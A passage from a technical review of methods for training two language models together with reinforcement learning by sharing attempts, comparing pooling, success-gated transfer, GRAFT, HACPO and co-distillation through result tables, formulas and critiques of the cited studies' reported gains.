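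| | Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.214 |
| Two sizes of Llama3.2 | 1B-Instruct | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.171 |
| | 3B-Instruct | 0.289 | 0.351 | 0.294 |

In four of the six pairs, both models scored higher than before training but lower than when trained alone. In the pair of Llama models, the larger one gained half a point and the smaller one lost about one, but both changes are too small to mean much. Only the two versions of Qwen3-4B clearly scored lower than before training.

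One likely reason is that these two models had less to gain from practice. Solo training added 4.9 points to Qwen3-4B and 1.0 to the instruction-tuned version, compared with 12.9 and 16.6 for the 1.7B and 4B base models. With GRPO instead of GSPO, solo training left the instruction-tuned model at 0.785, slightly below its starting score. But pooling also hurt these two models more, leaving each about 10 points below its solo score, compared with 4 to 5 points for the 1.7B and 4B base models.

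The table contains fewer independent results than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues print the same seven pooled benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B-Base in two different pairings, and do the same for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. The smallest loss is also doubtful, because the printed average for Llama3.2-1B-Instruct when paired with Qwen is 0.214, but its seven scores average 0.225, which would put it above the solo run. The other losses range from 2.3 to 10.8 points, and most are too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

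These runs combine a pooled baseline with a mismatch in the text, so they can't show which did more harm. Liu and colleagues tested the mismatch more cleanly. They trained two Qwen models on pooled attempts with a pooled baseline, either treating the peer's attempts as the learner's own or correcting for the mismatch by using the peer's recorded probabilities in a clipped importance ratio. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished at 58% without the correction and 69% with it. Without the correction, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached about 54% and then fell to 46%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 11-point difference suggests that the mismatch alone can substantially reduce accuracy.

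Pooling works much better when the models are alike. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on automatically checked puzzles. Each copy treated its peers' attempts as its own. In the best setting, each copy trained on its own answers for half the questions in each round and on a peer's answers for the other half, and total reward during training was 94% higher than without sharing.

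Both causes of harm were weaker in this set-up. The copies started out identical, so at first each was as likely to generate another copy's text as its own. The agents also shared each question with all eight of one agent's answers, so GRPO could compare those answers with one another instead of with a different model's. Some of the gain may have come from selection, because the agents discarded shared groups that carried no learning signal and then chose which of the rest to use, which the solo runs could not do.

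Even these copies could gain less from sharing more. When three-quarters of the questions came from peers, total reward was 68% above the solo level instead of 94%, and rewards swung up and down during training. Amico and colleagues think better-performing agents were learning from the answers of worse-performing ones, and that the quality of the shared pool fell because each agent contributed too few answers of its own.

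## Sharing only where the learner fails

In naive pooling, a learner trains on its peer's attempts at every problem, including problems it can already solve alone. Alternatively, it can use a peer's attempts only when all of its own attempts at a problem fail. Such an all-fail group provides no training signal, so replacing it loses nothing. On every other problem, the learner trains on its own attempts as usual.

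### Three levels of sharing

Liu and colleagues compared this approach with two broader kinds of sharing, adding each to the same GRPO training:

- Peer Rollout Pooling (PRP) shares whole rollouts, with advantages calculated over the whole pool.
- Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing (XGRPO) shares only rewards. Each model trains on its own attempts but partly grades them against the pool's results.
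- Success-Gated Transfer (SGT) shares one verified solution, and only when the learner has none and a peer has at least one.

Suppose each model makes five attempts at a problem, as in these experiments. The learner fails all five and its peer gets two right. The pool of ten then has a mean reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Under PRP, the learner trains on the two right solutions with an advantage of +2 each and on all eight wrong attempts with −0.5 each. Under XGRPO, the pooled comparison gives the learner's five failures −0.5 each, which the method then scales down. Training makes those failures less likely but doesn't show the learner a right solution. Under SGT, the learner imitates one of the two right solutions, chosen at random.

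The imitation in SGT is an extra term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+0.1\,g\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $y$ is the peer's solution to problem $x$, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the learner assigns to each token given the ones before it. The gate $g$ is 1 when the learner has no correct attempt and the peer has one, and 0 otherwise. The extra term has no baseline and no importance ratio, so it avoids both problems of naive pooling, but the learner learns nothing from it about wrong attempts.

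Liu and colleagues measured the bracketed term on the solutions that passed the gate. It averaged 0.32 for one model and 0.23 for the other, which means the models gave a typical token a probability of about 72% and 79%, respectively. The learners could therefore have written most of the individual steps in these solutions, even though they had not found the solutions themselves.

### Effects on the stronger and the weaker model

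The main test paired Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH problems. Liu and colleagues call the Qwen3 model the weaker one, but the gap may be very small. On a sample of 500 problems, Qwen3 solved 65.4% and Qwen2.5-Math solved 64.8%.

PRP helped the stronger model during parts of training but hurt the weaker one more, and the pair's average accuracy fell below that of solo training. The weaker model moved further from its reference copy, as we would expect if many of the peer's attempts were text it would rarely write itself. The stronger model's answers became less varied. These runs included the importance correction, and PRP did much worse without it.

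XGRPO stayed at or above the solo control for most of training on both models. Each model still trains only on its own text, so the method can't do much harm, but it also can't give a learner a solution that the learner has never found.

SGT did best, raising the stronger model's accuracy by 17.9 points and the weaker model's by 25.3, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 for solo training. Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so SGT's one-point lead with the stronger model could easily be chance.

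The methods differ even more in extra computation than in scores. On a batch of 256 problems with about 3.2 million tokens of attempts, XGRPO needed no extra model work. SGT needed the learner to process 21,168 more tokens, or 0.65% of the batch. PRP needed each learner to score its peer's attempts, which added as many tokens as the whole batch. These token counts don't measure running time, and a model can score existing text much faster than it can generate it.

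SGT adds little computation because the models rarely share solutions. In that batch, the stronger model received a solution on 9 problems and the weaker one on 7. Both models failed every attempt on another 61 problems, so neither could help the other. On the 9 problems where Qwen3 helped the stronger model, only 12 of Qwen3's 45 attempts were correct, so the stronger model might have solved some of these problems with a few more tries.

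The gate opens more often on other tasks. With three Qwen models, it opened on 9% of MATH problems but 31% of those in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. When Llama-3.2-3B was paired with Ministral-3B, SGT beat solo training by 10 to 30 points on several question-answering benchmarks.

Gains that large may partly come from learning the answer format. The verifier accepted an answer only if the text inside a marked box exactly matched the expected string. Several models started with very low scores under this rule, and training lasted only 50 steps. If a model solves a problem but formats every answer wrongly, the result is an all-fail group, and a peer's solution then provides an example of the right format. This helps the model, but a few formatted examples might do the same without a peer.

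Liu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the exchange matters. They trained each model alone, then fine-tuned it on its peer's correct solutions. The models scored 8.1 and 6.9 points below solo training. This suggests that a learner should keep practising on its own attempts while it imitates a peer, but the experiment doesn't isolate timing, because the fine-tuning stage also used twenty times the learning rate and wasn't limited to problems the learner had failed.

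### Replacing the whole group

SGT gives the learner one right solution. GRAFT, the method that Jang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gives it the peer's whole group, including the wrong attempts. The name stands for Gated Replacement of Answer-Failed groups with peer Trajectories. It works in five steps:

1. GRAFT looks for problems where the learner failed all eight attempts and the peer had at least one success and one failure. A peer group with eight successes would have zero advantages too.
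2. It balances the exchange. It counts the suitable problems in each direction and uses the smaller count as the target for both. It prefers problems on which the peer had more successes, and it keeps any that tie for the last place.
3. It replaces the learner's group with the peer's. The advantages stay as the peer calculated them, so GRAFT compares the peer's attempts only with one another.
4. It gives each attempt a compatibility score, drops those that score 0.8 or less, and weights the rest.
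5. The learner trains on its own attempts first and on the peer's last.

The compatibility score measures how natural an attempt is for the learner. If $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the score and weight of an attempt $o$ are

$$s(o)=\exp\big(\bar\ell_{\text{learner}}(o)-\bar\ell_{\text{peer}}(o)\big),\qquad w(o)=\begin{cases}\min(s(o),1) & \text{if } s(o)>0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

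Each model splits the text into tokens in its own way. Roughly, an attempt passes if the learner assigns its average token more than 80% of the probability that the peer did. The same threshold applies to right and wrong attempts.

GRAFT also uses an importance ratio, but divides by the learner's own earlier probabilities instead of the peer's. The ratio therefore starts at 1, so clipping doesn't block the peer's wrong attempts from the outset, which could happen under naive pooling.

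Suppose that in a batch of 128 problems, the peer could help the learner on ten and the learner could help the peer on four, so the target is four in each direction. On the ten problems, the peer got 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 attempts right. Two problems tie for fourth place, so GRAFT keeps the first five. It drops the other five, including those the peer solved only once or twice, perhaps by luck.

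On a problem with six right attempts out of eight, the peer's advantages are +0.58 for each right attempt and −1.73 for each wrong one.

| Peer attempts | Advantage | Compatibility score | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right | +0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.52 each |
| One right | +0.58 | 1.05 | 1 | +0.58 |
| One right | +0.58 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong | −1.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.56 |
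| One wrong | −1.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −1.47 |

The positive values add up to about +2.66 and the negative ones to about −3.03, so most of the pull towards the peer's style cancels out.

### Results for three pairs

Jang and colleagues tested GRAFT on three pairs made from SmolLM3-3B-Base, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base. They also ran SGT and HACPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, which uses a peer's attempts on every problem but gives them more weight when the peer is the more accurate model. The scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

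| Learner | Peer | Solo, 8 attempts | HACPO | SGT | GRAFT | Solo, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Qwen3 | 32.60 | 31.51 | 34.88 | 37.06 | 35.71 |
| Qwen3 | SmolLM3 | 31.20 | 27.24 | 31.24 | 33.44 | 32.43 |
| OctoThinker | Qwen3 | 21.18 | 20.89 | 21.93 | 23.47 | 23.39 |
| Qwen3 | OctoThinker | 31.20 | 28.42 | 31.00 | 32.78 | 32.43 |
| SmolLM3 | OctoThinker | 32.60 | 28.43 | 32.07 | 33.26 | 35.71 |
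| OctoThinker | SmolLM3 | 21.18 | 21.89 | 22.51 | 22.60 | 23.39 |

GRAFT beat the equal-rollout control in all six cases, by 0.66 to 4.46 points. In the first two pairs it also did at least as well as solo training with four times as many attempts. SGT beat the control in four cases, but one of those leads was only 0.04 points.

GRAFT's smallest gain, 0.66 points for SmolLM3, could be due to variation between runs. When Jang and colleagues repeated the solo and GRAFT runs three times, SmolLM3's solo score had a standard deviation of 1.48 points, more than twice that gain. The average gain was still positive for all six learners, ranging from 0.91 to 3.97 points.

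The results from the first pair probably overstate the method's benefit, because Jang and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold on that pair and fixed it before they ran the others. The average gain was 3.35 points in the first pair and 1.49 in the other two. For every method, they also reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which raises all the scores somewhat and may favour methods whose scores fluctuate more during training.

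Even so, GRAFT uses compute well compared with the baselines. For the first pair, training both models took 40.9 GPU-hours, compared with 28.6 for the two equal-rollout controls. The doubled controls took 43.1 GPU-hours and scored 2.48 points lower than GRAFT on average. A stronger baseline is dynamic sampling, in which a model working alone discards groups without a learning signal and samples again. It took 50.8 GPU-hours and scored about 1.5 points lower than GRAFT.

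Stored attempts from a peer's earlier solo run keep most of the gain. Improvements ranged from 0.80 to 2.68 points, and SmolLM3 did better with OctoThinker's stored attempts (34.66) than with OctoThinker training beside it (33.26). For the first pair, this version took 23.2 GPU-hours, excluding the solo runs that produced the attempts. Including those runs brings the total to about 52 GPU-hours, more than live exchange, so stored attempts save compute only if the solo runs have already been done.

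### Why the stronger model gained more

In the first pair, SmolLM3 was slightly stronger than Qwen3 and received help less often, since Qwen3 solved a much smaller share of SmolLM3's failures than SmolLM3 did of Qwen3's. Yet SmolLM3 gained 4.46 points and Qwen3 only 2.24. Over three runs, the gains were 3.97 and 1.86, so the difference doesn't come from one lucky run.

Balancing removes much of Qwen3's advantage in the number of solutions it receives. Qwen3 has fewer solutions to offer than SmolLM3, so the number it can offer usually sets the target for both directions. SmolLM3 then receives nearly every suitable group from Qwen3, while Qwen3 receives only some of SmolLM3's. This could make the gains more equal, but it doesn't explain why SmolLM3 gained twice as much.

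A better explanation is that SmolLM3 benefits more from any extra successes. Working alone with four times as many attempts, SmolLM3 gained 3.11 points and Qwen3 gained 1.23. With dynamic sampling, SmolLM3 gained 2.39 points and Qwen3 gained 1.39. Relative to each model's gain from the extra attempts, Qwen3 gained slightly more from its peer than SmolLM3 did.

The choice of peer mattered too, since SmolLM3 gained far less from OctoThinker than from Qwen3. Qwen3 may have offered methods that SmolLM3 lacked. After training with GRAFT, SmolLM3 solved the geometry problem in which it had earlier placed the seventh point on the line. It now gave the point an unknown height, as Qwen3 had, but calculated the area with a different formula. In this one hand-picked example, SmolLM3 adopted the useful step without copying the rest of Qwen3's solution.

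### Which parts of GRAFT matter

Jang and colleagues changed one part of GRAFT at a time on the first pair.

| Version | SmolLM3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full GRAFT | 37.06 | 33.44 |
| No compatibility weights or threshold | 28.70 | 30.93 |
| Weights but no threshold | 35.17 | 29.88 |
| No balancing | 35.06 | 32.96 |
| Peer attempts on randomly chosen problems | 34.66 | 31.86 |
| Peer attempts first | 34.61 | 31.73 |
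| Peer's and learner's groups pooled | 33.07 | 30.78 |
| Solo, 8 attempts | 32.60 | 31.20 |

Without any check on compatibility, both models did worse than when they trained alone. Using arbitrary peer attempts in an all-fail group is therefore unsafe, even though the learner has no correct attempts of its own there to lose. The harm comes from what the learner learns from the replacement, and it can extend to problems the learner already solves.

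In the row for randomly chosen problems, the learner received as many peer groups as before, but on problems picked without regard to who had failed. SmolLM3 still gained 2.06 points over the solo control and Qwen3 gained 0.66, about 46% and 29% of GRAFT's full gains. These are single runs, but they suggest that choosing problems the learner failed accounts for only part of the benefit. Some of the benefit may come from seeing compatible attempts by another model on any problem.

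Removing the balancing lowered Qwen3's score by only 0.48 points but SmolLM3's by 2.00. This is puzzling because the change should mainly affect Qwen3, which then receives many more peer groups. Qwen3 may have become a less useful peer once it trained on more of SmolLM3's work.

Chance could also explain part of the drop. The full method's 37.06 is the first of three runs that averaged 36.12, so the table probably overstates SmolLM3's losses by about a point. SmolLM3 scored 35.17 with no threshold, 34.17 at 0.7, 37.06 at 0.8 and 36.14 at 0.9, and we wouldn't expect the dip at 0.7 if the threshold had a smooth effect.

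Training on the peer's attempts last helps, but it is unclear why. Jang and colleagues expected the learner to have changed already by then, so that clipping would limit the peer's influence. Clipping became more common, but it still affected fewer than 0.5% of the peer's tokens, which seems too few to explain a difference of about two points.

Wrong attempts also help in a different kind of training. In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a copy of a model as its teacher and showed the copy the model's other attempts at the same problem. The teacher's preferences matched the verifier's marks best when it saw two successes and one failure. No second agent took part, but the result supports the idea that a wrong attempt makes a right one more informative.

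### Dropping only the unsuitable failures

Filtered Truncated Importance Sampling (F-TIS), the method of Blagoev and colleagues, selects individual attempts instead of problems. The learner uses a peer's attempts even on problems it solved itself. It keeps all the correct attempts and drops incorrect ones that differ too much from what it would write. The method caps importance weights at 2 so that no token counts too heavily.

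Right and wrong attempts are treated differently because a right attempt shows the learner what to do, even if it is unusual. A wrong attempt that the learner would never have made only trains it to avoid something it already avoids. Lowering the probability of that attempt can even make the learner's usual mistake more likely, as in the three-answer example of Liu and colleagues.

GRAFT drops unlikely attempts whether they succeed or fail, so the two methods treat unlikely successes differently. Both methods grade each model's attempts against that model's other attempts. F-TIS gives each question to one model, which generates all twelve attempts. When Blagoev and colleagues had both models attempt every question and graded the attempts together, performance dropped, mainly for the larger model. Pooling the two models' attempts also hurt both models in GRAFT.

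Blagoev and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The paired models improved more slowly at first than models trained alone but reached similar final accuracy. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the base model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 40.6% when trained alone and 47.0% when trained with a 3-billion-parameter base model. The larger model's score fell from 57.5% alone to 54.0% in that pairing, and it lost 5.5 and 6.2 points with two other partners. Training together seems to help the weaker model at the stronger one's expense.

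The exception was a 3-billion-parameter model specialised in code. It rose from 47.8% alone to 59.0% with a smaller code model that scored only 41.0% alone. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that the larger model had become too specialised in code and that the exchange restored some of its mathematical ability.

These results rest on few solo runs. The larger base model's three losses are all measured against the same solo score of 57.5%, so one lucky solo run would exaggerate all three. An unlucky solo run by the code model could also exaggerate its gain. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about two points.

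### Why HACPO did worse in a rival's tests

The sharpest disagreement in this work is over HACPO. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved both models in every pair they tried, but when Jang and colleagues ran it, it scored below the equal-rollout control in five of six cases, by up to 4.17 points.

Both studies used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so different models can't fully explain the conflicting results. In the original experiments, HACPO raised that model's average over solo training by 2.6 points with a larger Qwen3 partner and 2.9 with a small Llama one. In the later tests, the same model lost 3.96 points with SmolLM3 and 2.78 with OctoThinker. The gain with Llama makes it unlikely that HACPO fails whenever the partner comes from a different model family. SmolLM3 and OctoThinker may still have been unsuitable partners, and Zhang and colleagues tested neither.

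The settings differed in ways that could matter. Zhang and colleagues adjusted HACPO's settings for each pair and trained for one pass through the data. Jang and colleagues used one released configuration for all pairs and trained for three passes. In the first pair, Qwen3 reached its best HACPO score about a quarter of the way through the run, during the first pass, while the solo model kept improving until near the end. HACPO may therefore speed up early learning and then stall, which would produce a gain after one pass and a loss after three.

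Scores on MATH-500 fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 64.5% over five seeds when trained alone and 68.1% with HACPO. Jang and colleagues trained the same model alone for longer, and it reached 70.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled answers differently when testing, but a longer solo run might have caught up with HACPO in the original experiments too.

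The HACPO implementation may also have been at fault. Jang and colleagues had an interest in GRAFT winning, but they did try HACPO without the penalty for moving away from a reference model and with smaller batches per update, and they reported the version that worked best.

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues restricted HACPO's peer training to the problems GRAFT would select, so peer attempts reached the learner on far fewer problems. If those attempts had caused the harm, the scores should have moved back towards the solo level. Qwen3 recovered only slightly, from 27.24 to 27.79, and SmolLM3 fell further, from 31.51 to 28.97. Both remained more than three points below solo training. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from how this version of HACPO trains on the learner's own attempts, with much tighter clipping, a different baseline and fewer updates per batch. A solo run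 with those same settings would test this, but they don't report one.

The revised paper by Zhang and colleagues cites work from August 2026 but doesn't discuss GRAFT. For now, the later tests are good evidence that HACPO's gains don't carry over automatically to new models and longer training. They are weaker evidence that using a peer only on the learner's failures is better in general, because Jang and colleagues ran HACPO only once per pair and didn't test GRAFT on the pairs used to choose HACPO's settings.

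## Which side gains, and how the size of the gap matters

Zhang and colleagues tested HACPO, their capability-weighted method, on six pairs of models whose starting gaps ranged from about 3 to 16 points. If the size of the gap decides which model gains, their results should show it. Jang and colleagues could not reproduce HACPO's gains with other peers and longer training, so the results below may not carry over to other settings.

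### How HACPO treats each side

HACPO (Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Policy Optimization) measures how often each model is right on the current batch of problems and uses the ratio twice. Let $P$ be the learner's average score on the batch and $P'$ its peer's, and let $\bar r$ and $\bar r'$ be their average scores on one problem. The learner's reward baseline for that problem is

$$b=\tfrac12\left(\bar r+\frac{P}{P'}\,\bar r'\right).$$

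The learner then multiplies the advantage of every peer attempt by $P'/P$, so a weak learner gives more weight to a strong peer's attempts than the strong peer gives to the weak learner's.

Suppose the stronger model gets 60% of the batch right and the weaker one 40%, and on one problem they get 6 of 8 and 2 of 8 attempts right. The stronger model's baseline is 0.5625 and the weaker one's is 0.375. To weight the other model's attempt, HACPO subtracts the learner's baseline from the reward, divides by the standard deviation of all sixteen rewards, which is 0.5, and multiplies by the ratio of the other model's accuracy on the batch to the learner's. A right attempt by the weaker model then has a weight of (1 − 0.5625) / 0.5 × 0.667, about 0.58, in the stronger model's training. A right attempt by the stronger model has a weight of (1 − 0.375) / 0.5 × 1.5, about 1.88, in the weaker model's training,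 more than three times as much. HACPO also reduces the weight of attempts that the learner would be unlikely to write.

The weaker model seems to depend on this extra weight. Using Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues removed the multiplier but kept the adjusted baseline. The small model's average fell from 0.493 to 0.462, slightly below its solo score of 0.467. The large model's average barely changed, from 0.601 to 0.598.

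### Gains in six pairs

The table lists the pairs by starting gap. It shows two gains for each, in percentage points: the gain over solo training with doubled rollouts, then the gain over the best of three solo runs (GRPO, GSPO and GSPO with doubled rollouts). All the trained averages are recalculated from the seven benchmark scores, because some of the printed averages don't match them.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Starting gap | Weaker: over doubled | Weaker: over best solo | Stronger: over doubled | Stronger: over best solo |
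|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.8 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +3.6 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.4 | +2.9 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +3.6 | +1.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.3 | +3.8 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.4 | +6.4 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 15.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 | +3.1 | +2.8 |

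Zhang and colleagues report that HACPO gains an average of 3.6 points over the doubled control. That figure covers only three of the six pairs, and it includes a gain of 5.6 points for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct that should be 3.8. Across all twelve results in the table, the average gain is 2.6 points over the doubled control and 1.8 over the best solo run. The second comparison slightly understates HACPO's gain, since the best of three runs will include some luck.

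Comparing against the doubled control makes some gains look larger than they are. Qwen3-4B scored 0.755 with HACPO, 6.4 points above the doubled control's 0.691. But plain GRPO scored 0.717 with half the control's rollouts, and HACPO's gain over that is 3.8 points.

Llama3.2-1B-Instruct is the exception in both of its pairs. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it scored below its doubled control, while its stronger peer gained. Its printed average is 0.214 against the control's 0.227, and averaging the benchmark scores gives 0.221 against 0.236. With the larger Llama model, the printed averages show a small gain (0.233 against 0.227), but the benchmark scores show a small loss.

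A misprint may explain that disagreement. The control's printed average of 0.227 would be correct if its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, were 0.007 instead of 0.070. The small Llama model would then have gained 0.6 points with the larger Llama and lost 0.5 with Qwen, and either difference could be due to chance. In a separate run with both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Gemma3-1B-Instruct, the small Llama model scored 1.8 points higher than a control with three times as many rollouts.

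### What six pairs can show about the gap

The stronger model gained in every pair, by 1.8 to 2.8 points over its best solo run, and its gain hardly changed with the gap. The weaker model's results varied much more, and the best and worst came from the two pairs with the widest gaps. Across the six pairs, the correlation between the starting gap and the weaker model's gain over its best solo run is about −0.3. With so few pairs, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.8 to be distinguishable from chance.

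Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The 15.4-point gap is between two versions of one model, while the 15.8-point gap is between models that differ in family, size and earlier training. The pairs also overlap, since they contain only seven different models and Qwen3-4B-Base appears in three pairs.

This overlap does allow a more useful comparison, with the learner held fixed while its peer changes. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.601 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.597 with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.603 with Qwen3-8B-Base. Those peers' untrained scores ranged from 0.289 to 0.441. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 0.493 with a peer that started at 0.412 and 0.496 with one that started at 0.180.

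If learners gained mainly by picking up solutions from a better model, the stronger peers should have helped more. Another model's attempts may be useful because they differ from the learner's own, even when they are usually wrong. Much of the gain may instead come from how HACPO mixes and weights two sets of attempts, whichever model wrote them. Pairing a model with a copy of itself under HACPO would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run.

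Which side gains more can also depend on the measure. On MATH-500, averaged over five seeds, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its doubled control by 2.84 points and the 4-billion-parameter model beat its own by 2.88. The gains are nearly equal in points, but they removed about 8% of the weaker model's remaining errors and 13% of the stronger one's. The weaker side also did not benefit most in GRAFT, where SmolLM3 gained more than the slightly weaker Qwen3.

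### Does the weaker model need a peer that is learning too?

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in several ways with help from the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column below leaves out AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems but counts for a seventh of the average.

| How the small model trained | Average | Without AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the frozen, untrained large model | 0.406 | 0.468 |
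| The same, plus GRPO | 0.408 | 0.464 |
| HACPO with the large model frozen and untrained | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Large model trained first, then distillation plus GRPO | 0.460 | 0.511 |
| Alone, with GSPO | 0.467 | 0.521 |
| HACPO with both models learning | 0.493 | 0.538 |

Joint training did best, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the small model benefits from a partner that is improving. But without AIME 2025, joint training's average lead over training with a frozen peer shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.6. A frozen peer also looks worse than no peer in the full average, but the two are level when AIME 2025 is excluded.

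The frozen model was also a poor teacher, because it was an untrained base model that the small model overtakes when it trains alone. The frozen model was therefore probably the weaker of the two for part of the run.

Training the large model first removes this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained it alone with doubled rollouts, and it reached 0.575. They then froze it and used it to teach the small model by distillation and GRPO together, but the small model reached only 0.460. The two stages took 6 hours 26 minutes, compared with 5 hours 31 minutes for HACPO, which also produced a better large model.

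However, this two-stage method is a weak baseline. Training both models separately with ordinary GSPO was faster, at 4 hours 9 minutes, and gave slightly better scores for both, at 0.467 and 0.578. HACPO took a third longer than separate training and scored 2.6 and 2.3 points higher.

The fairest test of whether the peer must keep learning would be to run HACPO with a trained, frozen model supplying checked attempts, but none of these runs did that. The closest evidence is still GRAFT's success with recorded attempts, which suggests that the peer needs to improve, but not necessarily through the exchange.

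A teacher that learns from its student's attempts can still become more helpful. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) used Qwen3-8B to guide two smaller Qwen3 base models. In their method, the verifier sets the average credit for an attempt, and the teacher spreads that credit over the tokens. They kept the teacher frozen in one version and, in the other, also trained it on the student's marked attempts through a small set of added parameters.

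In all four settings, students' average accuracy was 1.0 to 1.5 points higher with the adapted teacher than with the frozen one. With GRPO, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 27.5% alone, 29.9% with the frozen teacher and 31.1% with the adapted one. But the adapted teachers scored 0.8 to 2.3 points lower than the frozen teacher when they solved problems themselves. Adapting the teacher therefore helped the weaker side but made the stronger side worse, which may be acceptable if nobody plans to use the teacher afterwards.

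### When the small model writes every attempt

Kwon, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoDistill-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B together, but only the small model wrote attempts. The large model assigned probabilities to the text, which is much faster than generating it, and the small model learned from those probabilities. The large model also learned from the small model's attempts.

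The small model's reward for attempt $i$ combines the verifier's reward $r_i$ with a measure of how natural the text is for the large model:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_L(o_{i,t})}{\pi_S(o_{i,t})},\qquad \tilde A_i=\tilde r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\tilde r).$$

Here $\pi_L$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the large and small models give to token $t$ of the attempt, given the tokens before it. $N$ is the maximum length of an attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the large model's influence. Suppose a correct attempt has 1,000 tokens, the limit is 3,072, and the large model gives a typical token 74% of the probability that the small model gives it. The logarithm of 0.74 is about −0.3, so with $\alpha=1$ the attempt's reward falls by about 0.1.

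This extra term gives the small model a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. The verifier scores all the attempts the same, but the large model assigns some a higher probability than others, so their advantages differ.

With $G$ attempts per problem, the two losses, which training maximises, are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{small}}=\frac1{GN}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho^S_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho^S_{i,t})\,\tilde A_i\big),\qquad \rho^S_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_S(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{S,\text{old}}(o_{i,t})},$$

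$$\mathcal L_{\text{large}}=\frac1{GN}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho^L_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho^L_{i,t})\,\hat A_i\big),\qquad \rho^L_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_L(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{S,\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}.$$

The large model uses the ordinary advantage $\hat A_i$, computed only from the verifier's reward. Its importance ratio has the small model's probability in the denominator because the small model wrote the text. In naive pooling, such ratios can be far from 1. The extra reward reduces that problem by training the small model to write text that the large model might have written.

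The small model wrote 14 attempts per problem, and both models trained on the four with the highest combined reward and the four with the lowest. In some runs, the large model wrote the first 50 tokens of each attempt as a hint during the first pass through the data. The scores below are percentages averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
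| Untrained | 32.6 | 42.8 |
| Alone, with GRPO | 47.1 | 57.9 |
| GRPO plus distillation from a frozen large model | 48.3 | – |
| CoDistill-GRPO | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| CoDistill-GRPO with early hints | 49.9 | 53.7 |
| CoDistill-GRPO, then GRPO on the large model's own attempts | – | 57.3 |

The small model scored higher after joint training than after GRPO, by 1.6 points without hints and 2.7 with them. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best and worst of 14 attempts per problem, since GRPO had only 8. The frozen-teacher version also chose from 14 attempts, and Kwon and colleagues used whichever checkpoint of the large model taught best. Joint training beat the frozen teacher by only 0.5 points without hints and 1.6 with them. The benefit of the hints comes from one benchmark, AMC, where scores varied by several points between seeds.

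The large model improved by 10.9 points when it trained only on the small model's attempts, and it finished 5 points above the small model. This was still 4.2 points below its score from solo training, so it learned more from its own attempts. Some further training on its own attempts brought it to 57.3%, almost level with solo training.

The large model's owner saves time. A joint training step took 18% less time than a step training the large model alone, even though it updated two models, because the small model generates text much faster. That figure leaves out the extra attempts and the further solo training, but Kwon and colleagues found that the total time spent generating attempts was still lower when they included both.

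The method depends on keeping the two models close. When the large model didn't influence the reward and the selection of attempts, its training became unstable. Giving hints throughout training also failed. The small model often couldn't finish what the large one had started, and its accuracy dropped. The large model got worse from training on the poor attempts and didn't recover.

### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

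Kwon and colleagues offer another reason to train both models at once. A large model that has finished its own training may be too different from the small one to teach it well. Distillation researchers call this the capacity gap, meaning that past some point, a better teacher produces a worse student. Reports go back to at least 2016, but the older ones mostly concern students that match a teacher's full probabilities rather than learn from written reasoning.

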